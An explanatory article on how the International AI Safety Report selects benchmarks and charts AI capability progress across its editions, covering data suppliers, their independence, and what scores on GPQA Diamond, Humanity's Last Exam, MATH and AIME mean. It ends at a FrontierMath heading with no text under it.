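# How the International AI Safety Report Selects Benchmarks and Charts AI Progress

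## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what does its capability chapter try to show?

The International AI Safety Report is a government-backed series that summarises the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing code to generating images. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology publishes it. Each annual edition covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. The capability chapter comes first and is where a minister or an official would look to find out how fast AI is improving.

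### Mandate, writers and reviewers

The report's mandate dates from the first international AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries present, the European Union and the United Nations agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the task in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as building an evidence base for critical decisions about general-purpose AI.

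Governments support the report, but a team of more than 30 people writes it, led by the Chair, two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl for the 2026 edition) and chapter leads. The team has full discretion over the content, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for it. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat.

Governments contribute through the Expert Advisory Panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its members, who give technical feedback on drafts without endorsing any policy. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed a panel member from the US Department of Commerce, but the United States is not among the nominating countries listed in the 2026 Report, which include China, India and the UK.

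Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the panel, to senior advisers including Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, and the writers adopt the comments they think appropriate. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition, so companies whose systems the capability chapter assesses also commented on the text. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), excluded private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, then called for evidence from companies for the next round. That edition also let panel members record remaining disagreements, and Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member, objected that its general tone was too negative.

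The International AI Safety Report synthesises other people's research and recommends no policies. Its writers run no benchmark programme of their own, and its score charts use outside data. The closest they come to commissioning new evidence is the 2026 edition's forecasts and scenarios, which they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation.

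### The editions, and why one a year was too few

The 2025 Report covers evidence published before 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which scored well above every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a note and a chart at the front of the Report. He called the abstract reasoning result a breakthrough that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach, and he asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments.

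That October, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, introduced Key Updates, shorter documents published between the full editions because the field can change significantly within months, sometimes weeks. The First Key Update covers capabilities and their implications for several risks.

| Document | Published | Occasion | Where the capability evidence sits |
|---|---|---|---|
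| Interim Report | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Chapter 2 |
| 2025 Report | January 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | §1.2, §1.3 and the Chair's note on o3 |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | Between annual editions | The chapter "Capabilities" |
| 2026 Report | February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit | §1.2, §1.3 and a technical supplement |

The 2026 Report also becomes outdated. It draws on evidence published before December 2025, so by December 2026 the systems it describes will be at least a year old.

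### What the capability chapter contains

Chapter 1 of the 2026 Report has three sections. The first, §1.1, explains how developers build general-purpose AI, and the other two present measurements of what it can do.

§1.2, "Current capabilities", describes how capable AI systems were in late 2025. It lists tasks that most experts agree those systems could or could not perform, charts test scores from April 2023 to November 2025, and reviews the main weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues call this profile "jagged". Leading models scored over 90% on undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, but models often did poorly at counting the objects in a scene.

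§1.3, "Capabilities by 2030", covers where AI capabilities are heading, and much of it concerns inputs. The computing power used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, training datasets about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms between twofold and sixfold. The section then covers whether such growth can continue and sets out four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. It also charts the length of tasks that AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) can complete, and extends the trend line towards 2030. The chart of test scores is in §1.2 instead, as evidence of what systems can do now.

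A separate technical supplement gives more detail on the inputs, current benchmark performance and scaling laws. Scaling laws are the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power.

### What counts as evidence

AI research moves faster than peer review, and the writers accept sources that no journal has vetted. In exchange they commit themselves to citing only high-quality ones. The Interim Report gives six criteria for such a source:

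- It makes an original contribution that advances the field.
- It engages thoroughly with the existing literature and interprets it accurately.
- It discusses possible objections in good faith.
- It describes its methods clearly and examines the choice of them critically.
- It states its methodological limitations clearly.
- It has influenced the scientific community.

The 2025 Report repeats the list but calls the items "indicators", a softer word. They describe a good research paper, but a test score may reach the public in a company's launch announcement instead. None of the six items covers who ran the test or whether anyone outside the company repeated it.

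A second convention, an asterisk beside certain reference numbers, partly fills that gap. In the 2026 Report it marks "industry-affiliated references", meaning papers published by a for-profit AI company or papers where more than half of the authors work for one. In the Interim Report it marked anything published by an AI company, plus preprints on which at least 50% of the authors listed an AI company as their affiliation, so a preprint with exactly half its authors in industry would have been marked in 2024 but not in 2026. The 2025 Report cautions that the classification is based only on the affiliations printed in the publications and should not be treated as exhaustive.

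The asterisk is useful for assessing capability claims, but it is easy to read too much into it. Two of the most prominent figures in §1.2, scores of over 90% on undergraduate-level exams and over 80% on graduate-level science questions, are supported by starred references. The second reference is Google DeepMind's own technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models. The claim that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is supported by an unstarred news article in *Nature*. But the asterisk only shows who published a document, not who produced the numbers in it, so a reference by an independent author can be unstarred even if it quotes a company's score.

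### The vocabulary of a test score

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. For example, Humanity's Last Exam has more than 2,500 very hard questions, written by experts, in over 100 subjects. A system's *headline score* is the single percentage it achieves on a benchmark. According to the First Key Update, the best models had a headline score of about 26% on Humanity's Last Exam in August 2025, while models from early 2024 scored less than 5%.

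Researchers often give such a percentage meaning by comparing it with a *human baseline*, the score that a stated group of people achieved on the same benchmark. For ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a picture, the Interim Report notes that "human performance" consists of the labels that one graduate student assigned. An AI system that crosses the human line on an ImageNet chart has therefore scored higher than that student, not necessarily higher than people in general.

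A model's score also depends on two conditions of the test: its scaffold and its inference-time compute. A *scaffold* is software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. In a simple example from the 2025 Report, a model that can call a calculator does better on arithmetic than the same model without one. *Inference-time compute* is the computing power a model uses while answering, rather than during training. A chart in the 2026 Report shows one model, s1, scoring substantially higher on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions as researchers let it compute for longer before answering. Two headline scores for the same model can therefore differ without either being a mistake.

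*Data contamination* is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer instead of working it out. The First Key Update describes an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The analysis found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between the models' text and the benchmark's problems, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks, which suggests that the models had memorised part of the test. Bengio and colleagues report that most developers neither track nor disclose this kind of overlap, so a reader usually cannot tell how much it contributed to a score.

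### Scattered tests and the need for a rate

The International AI Safety Report says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. How long they can safely wait depends heavily on how quickly AI systems are improving, so they need a measure of that speed.

The research literature contains many separate tests, each with its own questions and scale. The 2026 Report finds no widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities and no single, continuously updated synthesis of them, which leaves policymakers with "a patchwork of benchmarks and sources". It describes itself as one of the existing static snapshots.

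AI systems' results vary widely between benchmarks. The First Key Update reports that the best systems' scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from almost 0% at the beginning of 2024 to about 40% late that year and over 60% by mid-2025. It also reports that the best agents completed only 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software company, and that the best model succeeded 12% of the time at open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip. These results can all be correct, but they can't be averaged into a single rate of progress, because ten percentage points on one test have no fixed relation to ten points on another. No single test can measure progress indefinitely either, because it stops distinguishing the best systems once they approach its practical ceiling, which researchers call saturation.

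Even within one benchmark, it can be hard to say what has improved. The Interim Report points out that researchers cannot observe a capability directly and must infer it from outputs produced under particular conditions. On MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, GPT-4 first scored 42.5%, and later work that still used GPT-4 reached 84.3%. A chart of the best score to date would show a steep climb, but much of it would come from people learning to get more out of an existing model. This distinction hardly matters for judging what AI can do today, but it matters a good deal for projecting future progress, because better ways of using old models and better new models may not continue to arrive at the same pace.

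AI systems often do well under controlled conditions and worse in real settings, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They cite a study in which an AI agent wrote functional code, but people still had to spend significant effort fixing its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. AI may therefore improve on benchmarks at a different rate than it becomes useful or dangerous outside them.

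The chapter includes one measure of how fast AI capabilities are improving. The 2026 Report uses an estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human professional would need, has doubled about every seven months. Because the estimate is in hours and months, policymakers can reason with it in ways that exam percentages don't allow. However, it rests mainly on one line of research, which covers only software engineering.

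## Which benchmarks has each edition charted, and who supplied the numbers?

The four documents contain twelve charts based on tests of AI capabilities, and no test appears in the charts of all four. GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), MATH and SWE-bench come closest, each appearing in the charts of three.

Most of the numbers come from a few suppliers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, supplied data for every document, though for the Interim Report it supplied only figures on the computing power used in training. Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, supplied one chart. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, supplied two, one from a study comparing agents with human engineers (Wijk et al., 2024) and one from a study estimating time horizons (Kwa et al., 2025). Kiela and colleagues (2021) compiled results on older tests, and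 Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) tested s1, a model they had built. The remaining numbers come from AI developers' publications and from the papers that introduced the tests.

### The charts in each document

| Document | Test | Period | Systems shown | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | MNIST, ImageNet, Switchboard, SQuAD, GLUE, MMLU, BIG-Bench, GPQA, MATH | 1998–2024 | AI models against a human line | Kiela and colleagues for the older tests; the tests' own papers for MMLU, BIG-Bench and GPQA |
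| Interim Report | BIG-Bench, by model size | No time axis | Language models of different sizes | The BIG-Bench paper |
| 2025 Report, Chair's note | Tests including FrontierMath, ARC-AGI, AIME 2024 and SWE-bench | June 2023–December 2024 | Notable models, ending with o3 | OpenAI, Anthropic, the tests' creators and Epoch AI |
| 2025 Report | GPQA Diamond | June 2023–September 2024 | Models from GPT-4 to o1-preview | Epoch AI |
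| 2025 Report | The Interim Report's long comparison, updated | 1998–2024 | AI models against people | Kiela and colleagues; test papers and developers' publications |
| 2025 Report | MMLU, as a fixed standard for comparing prices | 2022–2024 | Six models, from GPT-3 to o1-mini | Developers' papers and price lists |
| 2025 Report | AI research engineering tasks, by time allowed | Agents released in 2024 | AI agents against human experts | Wijk and colleagues |
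| First Key Update | Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2024 to mid-2025 | Leading systems | Scale AI |
| First Key Update | SWE-bench Verified | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Best systems | Epoch AI |
| 2026 Report | SWE-bench Verified, MATH, FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond | April 2023–November 2025 | Leading systems | Epoch AI |
| 2026 Report | AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, by inference-time compute | No time axis | s1 only | Muennighoff and colleagues |
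| 2026 Report | Time horizon at 80% success on software tasks | About six years to 2025 | AI agents | Kwa and colleagues |

Other charts in the same chapters show inputs, such as training compute, or financial figures, such as AI companies' revenue. The Interim Report and the 2025 Report both chart training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word, against the computing power used in training. The 2026 edition has further benchmark results in its technical supplement.

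The sources for the long-term comparison of AI with people changed between editions. The Interim Report cites three papers for MMLU, BIG-Bench and GPQA, none of them starred as industry work, and gives no source for the MATH scores. For the first three tests, the 2025 Report cites seven references. Four are starred, including publications by OpenAI and Anthropic. The lines for these tests therefore start with the test creators' results and continue partly with developers' results.

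Bengio and colleagues describe the price chart as mainly illustrative, because both the prices and the MMLU scores depend on how people measure them.

### Tests that appear only in the text

Each document also reports results that it does not chart. These are the main ones.

| Document | Test | Result in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | Forecasting questions | Language model systems matched expert forecasters' combined performance |
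| 2025 Report | Codeforces, a competitive programming site | o1 did better than 89% of human competitors |
| 2025 Report | 77 agent tasks, from website exploits to training models | Nearly 40% solved, similar to people given 30 minutes per task |
| First Key Update | International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal level, five of six problems |
| First Key Update | GPQA Diamond and AIME | Improvement, with no scores |
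| First Key Update | Time horizon at 50% success | From 18 minutes to over two hours in a year |
| First Key Update | LiveCodeBench Pro, a newer programming test | 53% on medium problems and 0% on hard ones, without external tools |
| 2026 Report | MMLU | Over 90% |
| 2026 Report | International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal level, five of six problems |
| 2026 Report | AI research engineering tasks | Ahead of people on two-hour tasks, lower success at eight hours |
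| 2026 Report | Questions about everyday culture | 79% correct for the United States, 12% for Ethiopia |

Many of the weakest results are in this second table. The charts in the First Key Update show two rising lines, while the 0% on hard programming problems and the low scores on simulated office work appear only in the text. Some weak results were charted. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low, and the 2025 chart of research engineering shows human experts ahead of AI when both have eight hours or more. The 2026 edition reduced that last comparison to a sentence.

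### What entered and what left

The Interim Report's main chart covers 26 years and starts with tests such as MNIST, a test of handwritten digit recognition. Some of the early results came from systems that were not general-purpose AI. The 2025 Report kept this chart and added a separate one for GPQA Diamond, a particularly difficult subset of GPQA.

The Chair's late note on o3 added FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), ARC-AGI (abstract reasoning puzzles), AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench to the 2025 Report, so OpenAI's choice of what to announce in effect shaped the report's most prominent chart.

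Nine months later, the First Key Update had only two capability charts. One showed SWE-bench, carried over in its Verified version, and the other showed Humanity's Last Exam, which was new. On the day the Update came out, the Chair and the two lead writers wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) that the best FrontierMath score had risen from about 10% to about 25% since the start of the year, and that leading models scored 85% on GPQA Diamond, up from about 75% in December 2024. The Update charts neither of these tests. It does chart SWE-bench, which their list of striking results leaves out.

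The 2026 Report put MATH, FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond back into a chart alongside SWE-bench Verified. It dropped Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI, which had each been charted once. AIME 2024 returned, but only to show how extra inference-time compute affects one model's performance. MMLU, which had been in two of the 2025 charts, now appears only in the text. The time horizon, which the First Key Update covered in a sentence, now appears in a chart that uses a success rate of 80% rather than 50%.

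These changes make it hard to follow one test from edition to edition. Only GPQA and MATH appear in charts in all three reports (Interim, 2025 and 2026). The source of the GPQA scores changes between reports, and the captions in the first two name no source for the MATH scores. The 2025 Report has two charts that include GPQA, with scores from different suppliers.

The Second Key Update, published in November 2025, covers safeguards and risk management. Bengio and colleagues report the number of companies with safety frameworks (at least 12) rather than test scores. No Key Update is known to have followed the 2026 Report. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a web page last revised on 1 June 2026, still reports two Key Updates since January 2025.

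### Is there a rule for choosing tests?

None of the four documents states its criteria for choosing benchmarks. The writers call the charted tests "key", "select" or "various" benchmarks, and the Interim Report's six criteria for a good source apply to publications, not to tests. Readers can only infer the likely criteria by comparing the tests that were charted with those that were not.

Difficulty is probably one criterion for choosing benchmarks. Bengio described the tests in his note on o3 as some of the field's most challenging, and the Report stopped charting MMLU once leading models had passed 90%. But MATH is on the main chart in the 2026 Report, even though the 2025 Report gives o1 a score of 94.8% on it, level with a Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist. The 2026 caption says MATH shows especially clearly how much reasoning systems improved, so the writers seem willing to keep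 a nearly solved test when it illustrates a point.

The choice of domains also looks deliberate. All four tests on the main 2026 chart cover programming, mathematics or science. In the Chair's note, Bengio linked earlier advances in science and programming to growing evidence of cyber and biological risks. The First Key Update singles out mathematical reasoning because it also helps with verifying safety-critical software and with AI research. No chart covers performance across languages and cultures, where models are much more uneven.

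A computer can also check the answers to these four tests, which probably affects the picture of progress more than the other criteria do. Bengio and colleagues say that reasoning models have advanced most where answers are easy to verify. Developers train such models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works best where answers are easy to check. A chart that uses only checkable tests is therefore likely to show AI where it is improving fastest. In the same article, Bengio and colleagues report success rates below 40% on realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service.

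It would also be sensible to require a long enough run of scores, and the main 2026 chart covers more than two and a half years. However, that span is weak evidence that the report applied such a requirement, because testers can run old models on a new test and add the earlier scores afterwards.

Testing by someone other than the model's developer best fits the 2026 choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond and a version of MATH among the tests that the institute runs itself. It does not list MMLU among them, and the institute relies on outside leaderboards for ARC-AGI. The charts also came to rely less on developers as sources. The Chair's chart in January 2025 drew partly on OpenAI and Anthropic, but none of the three capability charts in the 2026 Report has a starred source, although the MMLU and GPQA scores in its text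 do.

That is still only a correlation. Epoch AI's list is more recent than the 2026 Report, since it includes tests Epoch AI launched in mid-2026. It also includes tests that no edition has charted, such as chess puzzles. The Report may have taken four lines from one database simply for convenience.

### How Epoch AI assembles its scores

Epoch AI keeps its scores in a database called the Benchmarking Hub. Its staff produce some of the scores by testing models themselves. Others come from leaderboards that outside groups maintain, including those for Aider Polyglot (a programming test) and both versions of ARC-AGI. Epoch AI uses 59 of the Hub's benchmarks, covering 2023 onwards, to calculate a combined index for 264 models.

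The institute's version of a test sometimes differs from the familiar one. For MATH, it runs only Level 5, the hardest of five difficulty levels. The caption in the 2026 Report lists the test only as "MATH". If the charted line shows Level 5 scores, as seems likely, it is not comparable with the full-test scores in earlier editions.

Epoch AI's scores can also be lower than those that developers announce, and they can arrive months later. A developer can choose the scaffold and the amount of inference-time compute that suit its model, and it can publish results before anyone outside the company can use the model. Epoch AI has to wait for access and then uses its own set-up.

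The editions differ, for example, on how well the best systems did on SWE-bench Verified in 2024. In the text of the 2025 Report, the top success rate on a high-quality subset of SWE-bench, evidently SWE-bench Verified, rose from 22% in April to 45% in August. OpenAI announced in December that o3 had scored about 72%. But the First Key Update, which uses Epoch AI's data, shows a top score of 41% late in 2024 and above 60% only in 2025.

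The gap exists partly because the Chair's chart plots o3 at its announcement date and every other model at its release date. Test conditions may also contribute. According to the chart's caption, o3 and some other recent models benefited from better scaffolds and more computation.

On FrontierMath, the rate of progress depends heavily on whose scores are used. OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3 in December 2024. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported that the best score had risen from about 10% to about 25%. Measured by developers' announcements, it would barely have moved in those ten months.

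A trend line needs comparable scores, and a supplier that tests every model itself is better placed to provide them. The 2026 Report was therefore right to prefer one for its main chart, provided readers understand that Epoch AI's scores may lag behind the companies' own claims. A uniform set-up can understate the ability of a model that needs a different scaffold, and the developer's number may be a better guide to what a model can do with generous resources.

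### How independent are the suppliers?

Epoch AI researchers helped write three of the four documents. Tamay Besiroglu was in the writing group for the Interim Report, Besiroglu and Anson Ho for the 2025 Report, and Ho for the 2026 Report. The First Key Update lists no writer from Epoch AI, but one of its two capability charts uses Epoch AI data. The contributor lists don't show who wrote which section, so it is unclear whether Besiroglu or Ho helped choose their employer's data.

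The institute also has financial ties to companies whose models it scores. According to Epoch AI's *epoch impact report 2025*, Google DeepMind commissioned the institute's study of AI in 2030, which extrapolated trends in computing power, electricity and data and found that the likely bottlenecks could probably be overcome. OpenAI funded FrontierMath's creation and has access to most of its problems and solutions, although Epoch AI keeps a smaller set back. One of the four lines on the main 2026 chart therefore comes from a test that a leading competitor paid for. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but the "outside testing" is less independent than the term suggests.

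Epoch AI and METR between them supplied the main score chart and the time-horizon chart in the 2026 Report. They also jointly developed MirrorCode, a test described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), in which AI systems can spend weeks rebuilding real programs from scratch. The best model so far scores 56%. The two organisations measure different things, but policymakers should not treat their charts as coming from unconnected groups.

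Scale AI both helped create Humanity's Last Exam and supplied the scores, and its customers include companies that want to do well on such tests. The First Key Update at least alerts readers by marking Scale AI with an asterisk as an industry source.

Other contributors and reviewers offset these ties. The 2026 writing group also includes Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser. Both are well-known critics of how people interpret benchmarks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all review drafts, and each has an interest in objecting if a chart understates its models' performance. However, Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of Epoch AI, was an informal reviewer of the 2026 Report.

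Reviewers only comment on drafts, and the published account of the process doesn't mention anyone rerunning a test. Outsiders could rerun most of the tests in the main chart, because the questions in MATH, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified are public. FrontierMath's questions are mostly private, to keep them out of training data, so readers have to trust either Epoch AI or the developer for those results.

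## What do the charted tests ask, and what does a score on each mean?

Most of the lines in the Report's recent score charts come from six tests: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MATH, AIME, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. The first five consist of questions with one correct answer each. In SWE-bench Verified, the system must repair a computer program, and the grader runs the program to see whether the repair works. On all six, each item receives full credit or none, so a headline score is the share of items the system got right.

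| Test | Items | Form of the answer | Expected score from guessing | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | One of four options | 25% | About 65% to 70% for specialists |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Mostly a short exact answer | About 5% at most | None for the whole exam |
| MATH | 5,000 in the test set | A number or expression | Near 0% | 40% to 90%, from a few students |
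| AIME 2024 | 30 | A whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | Roughly a third for a typical contestant |
| FrontierMath | 338 since June 2026 | A short program that returns the answer | Near 0% | 19% for the average team in one contest |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | A change to existing code | Near 0% | None, only estimates of repair time |

### GPQA Diamond and the PhD-level experts

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA in 2023. People who held or were working towards doctorates in biology, physics and chemistry wrote multiple-choice questions in their own fields. Other specialists in the same field then attempted each question, as did skilled people from other fields, who had unlimited time to search the web. The 198 Diamond questions are ones that the specialists tended to get right and most of the non-specialists got wrong.

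The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA*, which documents its version of the test, includes an example question. It asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell apart two quantum states that last a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second. The shorter a state lasts, the less sharply defined its energy is. For the shorter-lived state, this uncertainty is a little under a millionth of an electronvolt. Only one option, a ten-thousandth of an electronvolt, is larger. A person has to know which principle applies to answer the question, but the arithmetic takes only a minute.

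Random guessing on questions with four options averages 25%. Epoch AI rescales scores for its combined index so that this average counts as zero. A raw score of 85% then becomes 80%, because it is 60 points above the guessing average out of a possible 75.

Bengio and colleagues write in §1.3 of the 2026 Report that leading models now exceed PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond. The press release, as carried in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), makes the broader claim that AI systems exceed such experts "on science benchmarks". The sentence in §1.3 gives no score for the experts, and other sources give different ones. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a list kept by an independent tester of AI models, puts PhD experts at 65% and skilled non-experts at 34%. The UK AI Security Institute puts the experts at 69.7% and attributes that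 figure to the GPQA paper.

The two figures probably come from different groups of people. In the GPQA paper, specialists scored 65% on the wider collection of questions, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. The 69.7% figure matches a result OpenAI published in September 2024, after recruiting people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. New recruits are a fairer baseline for Diamond because its questions were chosen partly based on the original specialists' answers.

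By late 2025, the best models clearly outscored both expert baselines. Bengio and colleagues put leading models at 85% that October, 15 points above the higher baseline. But the lead depended on the model and how a tester ran it. In the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 runs, only Gemini 3 Pro was convincingly above the experts, at 92.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7% and GPT-5.1 scored 65.2%. Gemini's run took 70 minutes, Claude's about five and GPT-5.1's about two, so the lower scores may partly reflect less time spent reasoning.

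Each expert worked alone, answering multiple-choice questions in one field. A model that exceeds them can answer exam questions in three sciences better than specialists answer them in their own, but this doesn't measure whether the model could design an experiment. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides separate evidence, using open-ended chemistry and biology questions and a different expert baseline. Models first reached that baseline in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. The International AI Safety Report's statement therefore holds up for answering questions, and the multiple-choice format doesn't fully explain why models outperform experts.

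### How much a score moves by chance

GPQA Diamond is a small test, and a model that happens to suit its 198 questions will look better than it is. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. If a system answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

A score of 85% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 198), or about 2.5 percentage points. The conventional 95% range is roughly two standard errors either way, so the score is compatible with an underlying ability anywhere between 80% and 90%. The formula is meant for questions drawn at random from a large pool of similar ones. Test-makers don't choose their questions that way, so the result is only a rough guide.

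The same score is much more precise on some tests than on others:

| Test, as commonly run | Items scored | Standard error at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 6.5 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.5 points |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3, private problems | 285 | 2.1 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI's version | 484 | 1.6 points |
| MATH, Level 5 only | About 1,300 | 1.0 point |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 0.7 points |

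Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested one of OpenAI's open models on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and settings. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test was too small to distinguish those differences from chance. Scores varied about as much when the prompt and settings stayed the same. Testers usually average the scores from 8 to 32 runs of GPQA Diamond. This removes most of the variation in the model's behaviour, but every run uses the same 198 questions, so averaging can't remove the luck in which questions the test contains.

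Bengio and colleagues reported that the best GPQA Diamond score rose from about 75% to 85% between December 2024 and October 2025. If the two scores were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about four points, so a ten-point rise is unlikely to be luck, but luck could easily explain a gap of two or three points between rival models on the same test.

### Humanity's Last Exam

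The non-profit Center for AI Safety built Humanity's Last Exam with Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions. One question asks for the closed syllables in a Biblical Hebrew text, according to recent scholarship on one tradition of pronunciation (University of Sydney, 2026). About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice. The rest need a short, exact answer, and a second AI model judges whether it matches the reference answer.

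No one has set a human baseline for the exam as a whole, and it would be hard to set one because the questions span more than 100 subjects. A specialist who does well on the Hebrew questions may be unable to answer the chemistry ones. A score of 26% therefore can't be called above or below human level. It is certainly higher than any one person would be likely to get without help, and probably lower than the contributors would get if each answered only the questions in their own subject.

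The organisers also tried every question on leading AI models before accepting it, and rejected any that a model answered correctly. This makes the early scores hard to interpret. Models from early 2024 scored below 5% partly because the questions they could answer had been excluded. A later model of equal ability would have failed a somewhat different set of questions and scored a little higher, so part of the first rise on the chart may reflect this selection rather than greater ability.

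The filter also made wrong reference answers more common among the questions that remained. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong reference answer and the models can solve 80% of the sound ones. Out of 100 submissions, 95 are sound, and 19 of those survive the filter. All five faulty questions will usually survive too, because a model's correct answer won't match the reference. The filter alone has then raised the faulty share from 5% to about 21%.

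*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports a high rate of doubtful answers in those two subjects, based on checks by human experts and the researchers' own software. It attributes the rate to the way the exam rewarded contributors. The exam's reviewers were told to look for questions with a single objectively correct answer, but they didn't have to verify an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes, even though the questions were supposed to defeat most specialists. The researchers published a smaller "gold" set of questions that had passed their checks.

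This error rate covers only chemistry and biology. The rate may be lower in mathematics, the exam's largest subject, because its answers are easier to verify. Until someone checks the other subjects as thoroughly, the highest score a system could reach by answering correctly is unknown. This hardly affected how to interpret a 26% score in 2025, but it matters more as scores rise.

### MATH and AIME

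Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH in 2021. It contains 12,500 problems from American school competitions, sorted into five levels of difficulty, and 5,000 of them form the test set. In one of the simpler problems, the solver must work out how many different pairs Tom can choose from a red marble, a green marble, a blue marble and three identical yellow ones. He can choose six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows, so the answer is seven.

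The grader compares only the final answer with the reference, and it must treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. A solution therefore earns full credit if its final number is right, even if the argument is faulty, and no credit if a slip in the last line of a sound argument makes the number wrong.

The human baseline for MATH rests on very little data. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to a handful of university students, who had an hour and did their calculations by hand. A student who disliked mathematics scored 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%, getting 18 of the 20 right and missing two through arithmetic errors. When the 2025 Report placed o1's 94.8% level with an Olympiad gold medallist, it was comparing the model with one person's hour of work. By the formula above, a score of 18 out of 20 has a standard error of nearly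 seven percentage points.

People also use the name MATH for different sets of problems. OpenAI has scored its recent reasoning models on a subset of 500, while Epoch AI's Level 5 version has about 1,300. Epoch AI tells each model to reason step by step, gives it no worked examples and leaves the randomness of its output at the default setting. Earlier researchers often included several solved problems in the prompt. All the problems and solutions have been public since 2021, so later models could easily have been trained on them.

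The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for school pupils who did well in an earlier round. There are two papers a year with 15 problems each, so the "AIME 2024" benchmark has 30. In that year's first problem, Aya walks nine kilometres and stops at a coffee shop. The outing takes 4 hours, including the stop. If she walks two kilometres an hour faster and spends the same time in the shop, it takes 2 hours 24 minutes. The problem asks how long the outing takes if she walks half a kilometre an hour faster than at first. Her original speed is 2.5 kilometres an hour and the stop lasts 24 minutes, so the answer is 204 minutes. Later problems are much harder.

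Every answer on the AIME is a whole number between 0 and 999, so a random guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. A typical contestant, from an already selected group, solves about four to six of the 15 problems. This human baseline is far better than the one for MATH because thousands of people take the same test under the same time limit, and they are competing to win.

AIME's weakness as a benchmark is its small size. It has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The 2026 Report charts results from Muennighoff and colleagues to show the effect of inference-time compute. They reported that forcing their model, s1, to reason for longer raised its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%, or from 15 correct answers to 17. The full curve covers a wider range of compute and shows a larger rise, so the overall effect is real, but the curve's upper end depends on a couple of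 problems.

The contest's problems and answers also appear online soon after students take it, so a model trained later in 2024 could have had the 2024 papers in its training data. Using a new paper each year prevents this only for models that finished training before the paper came out. Epoch AI runs a different test, the OTIS Mock AIME, whose problems imitate the contest's style, so its scores aren't interchangeable with scores on the official papers.

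### FrontierMath

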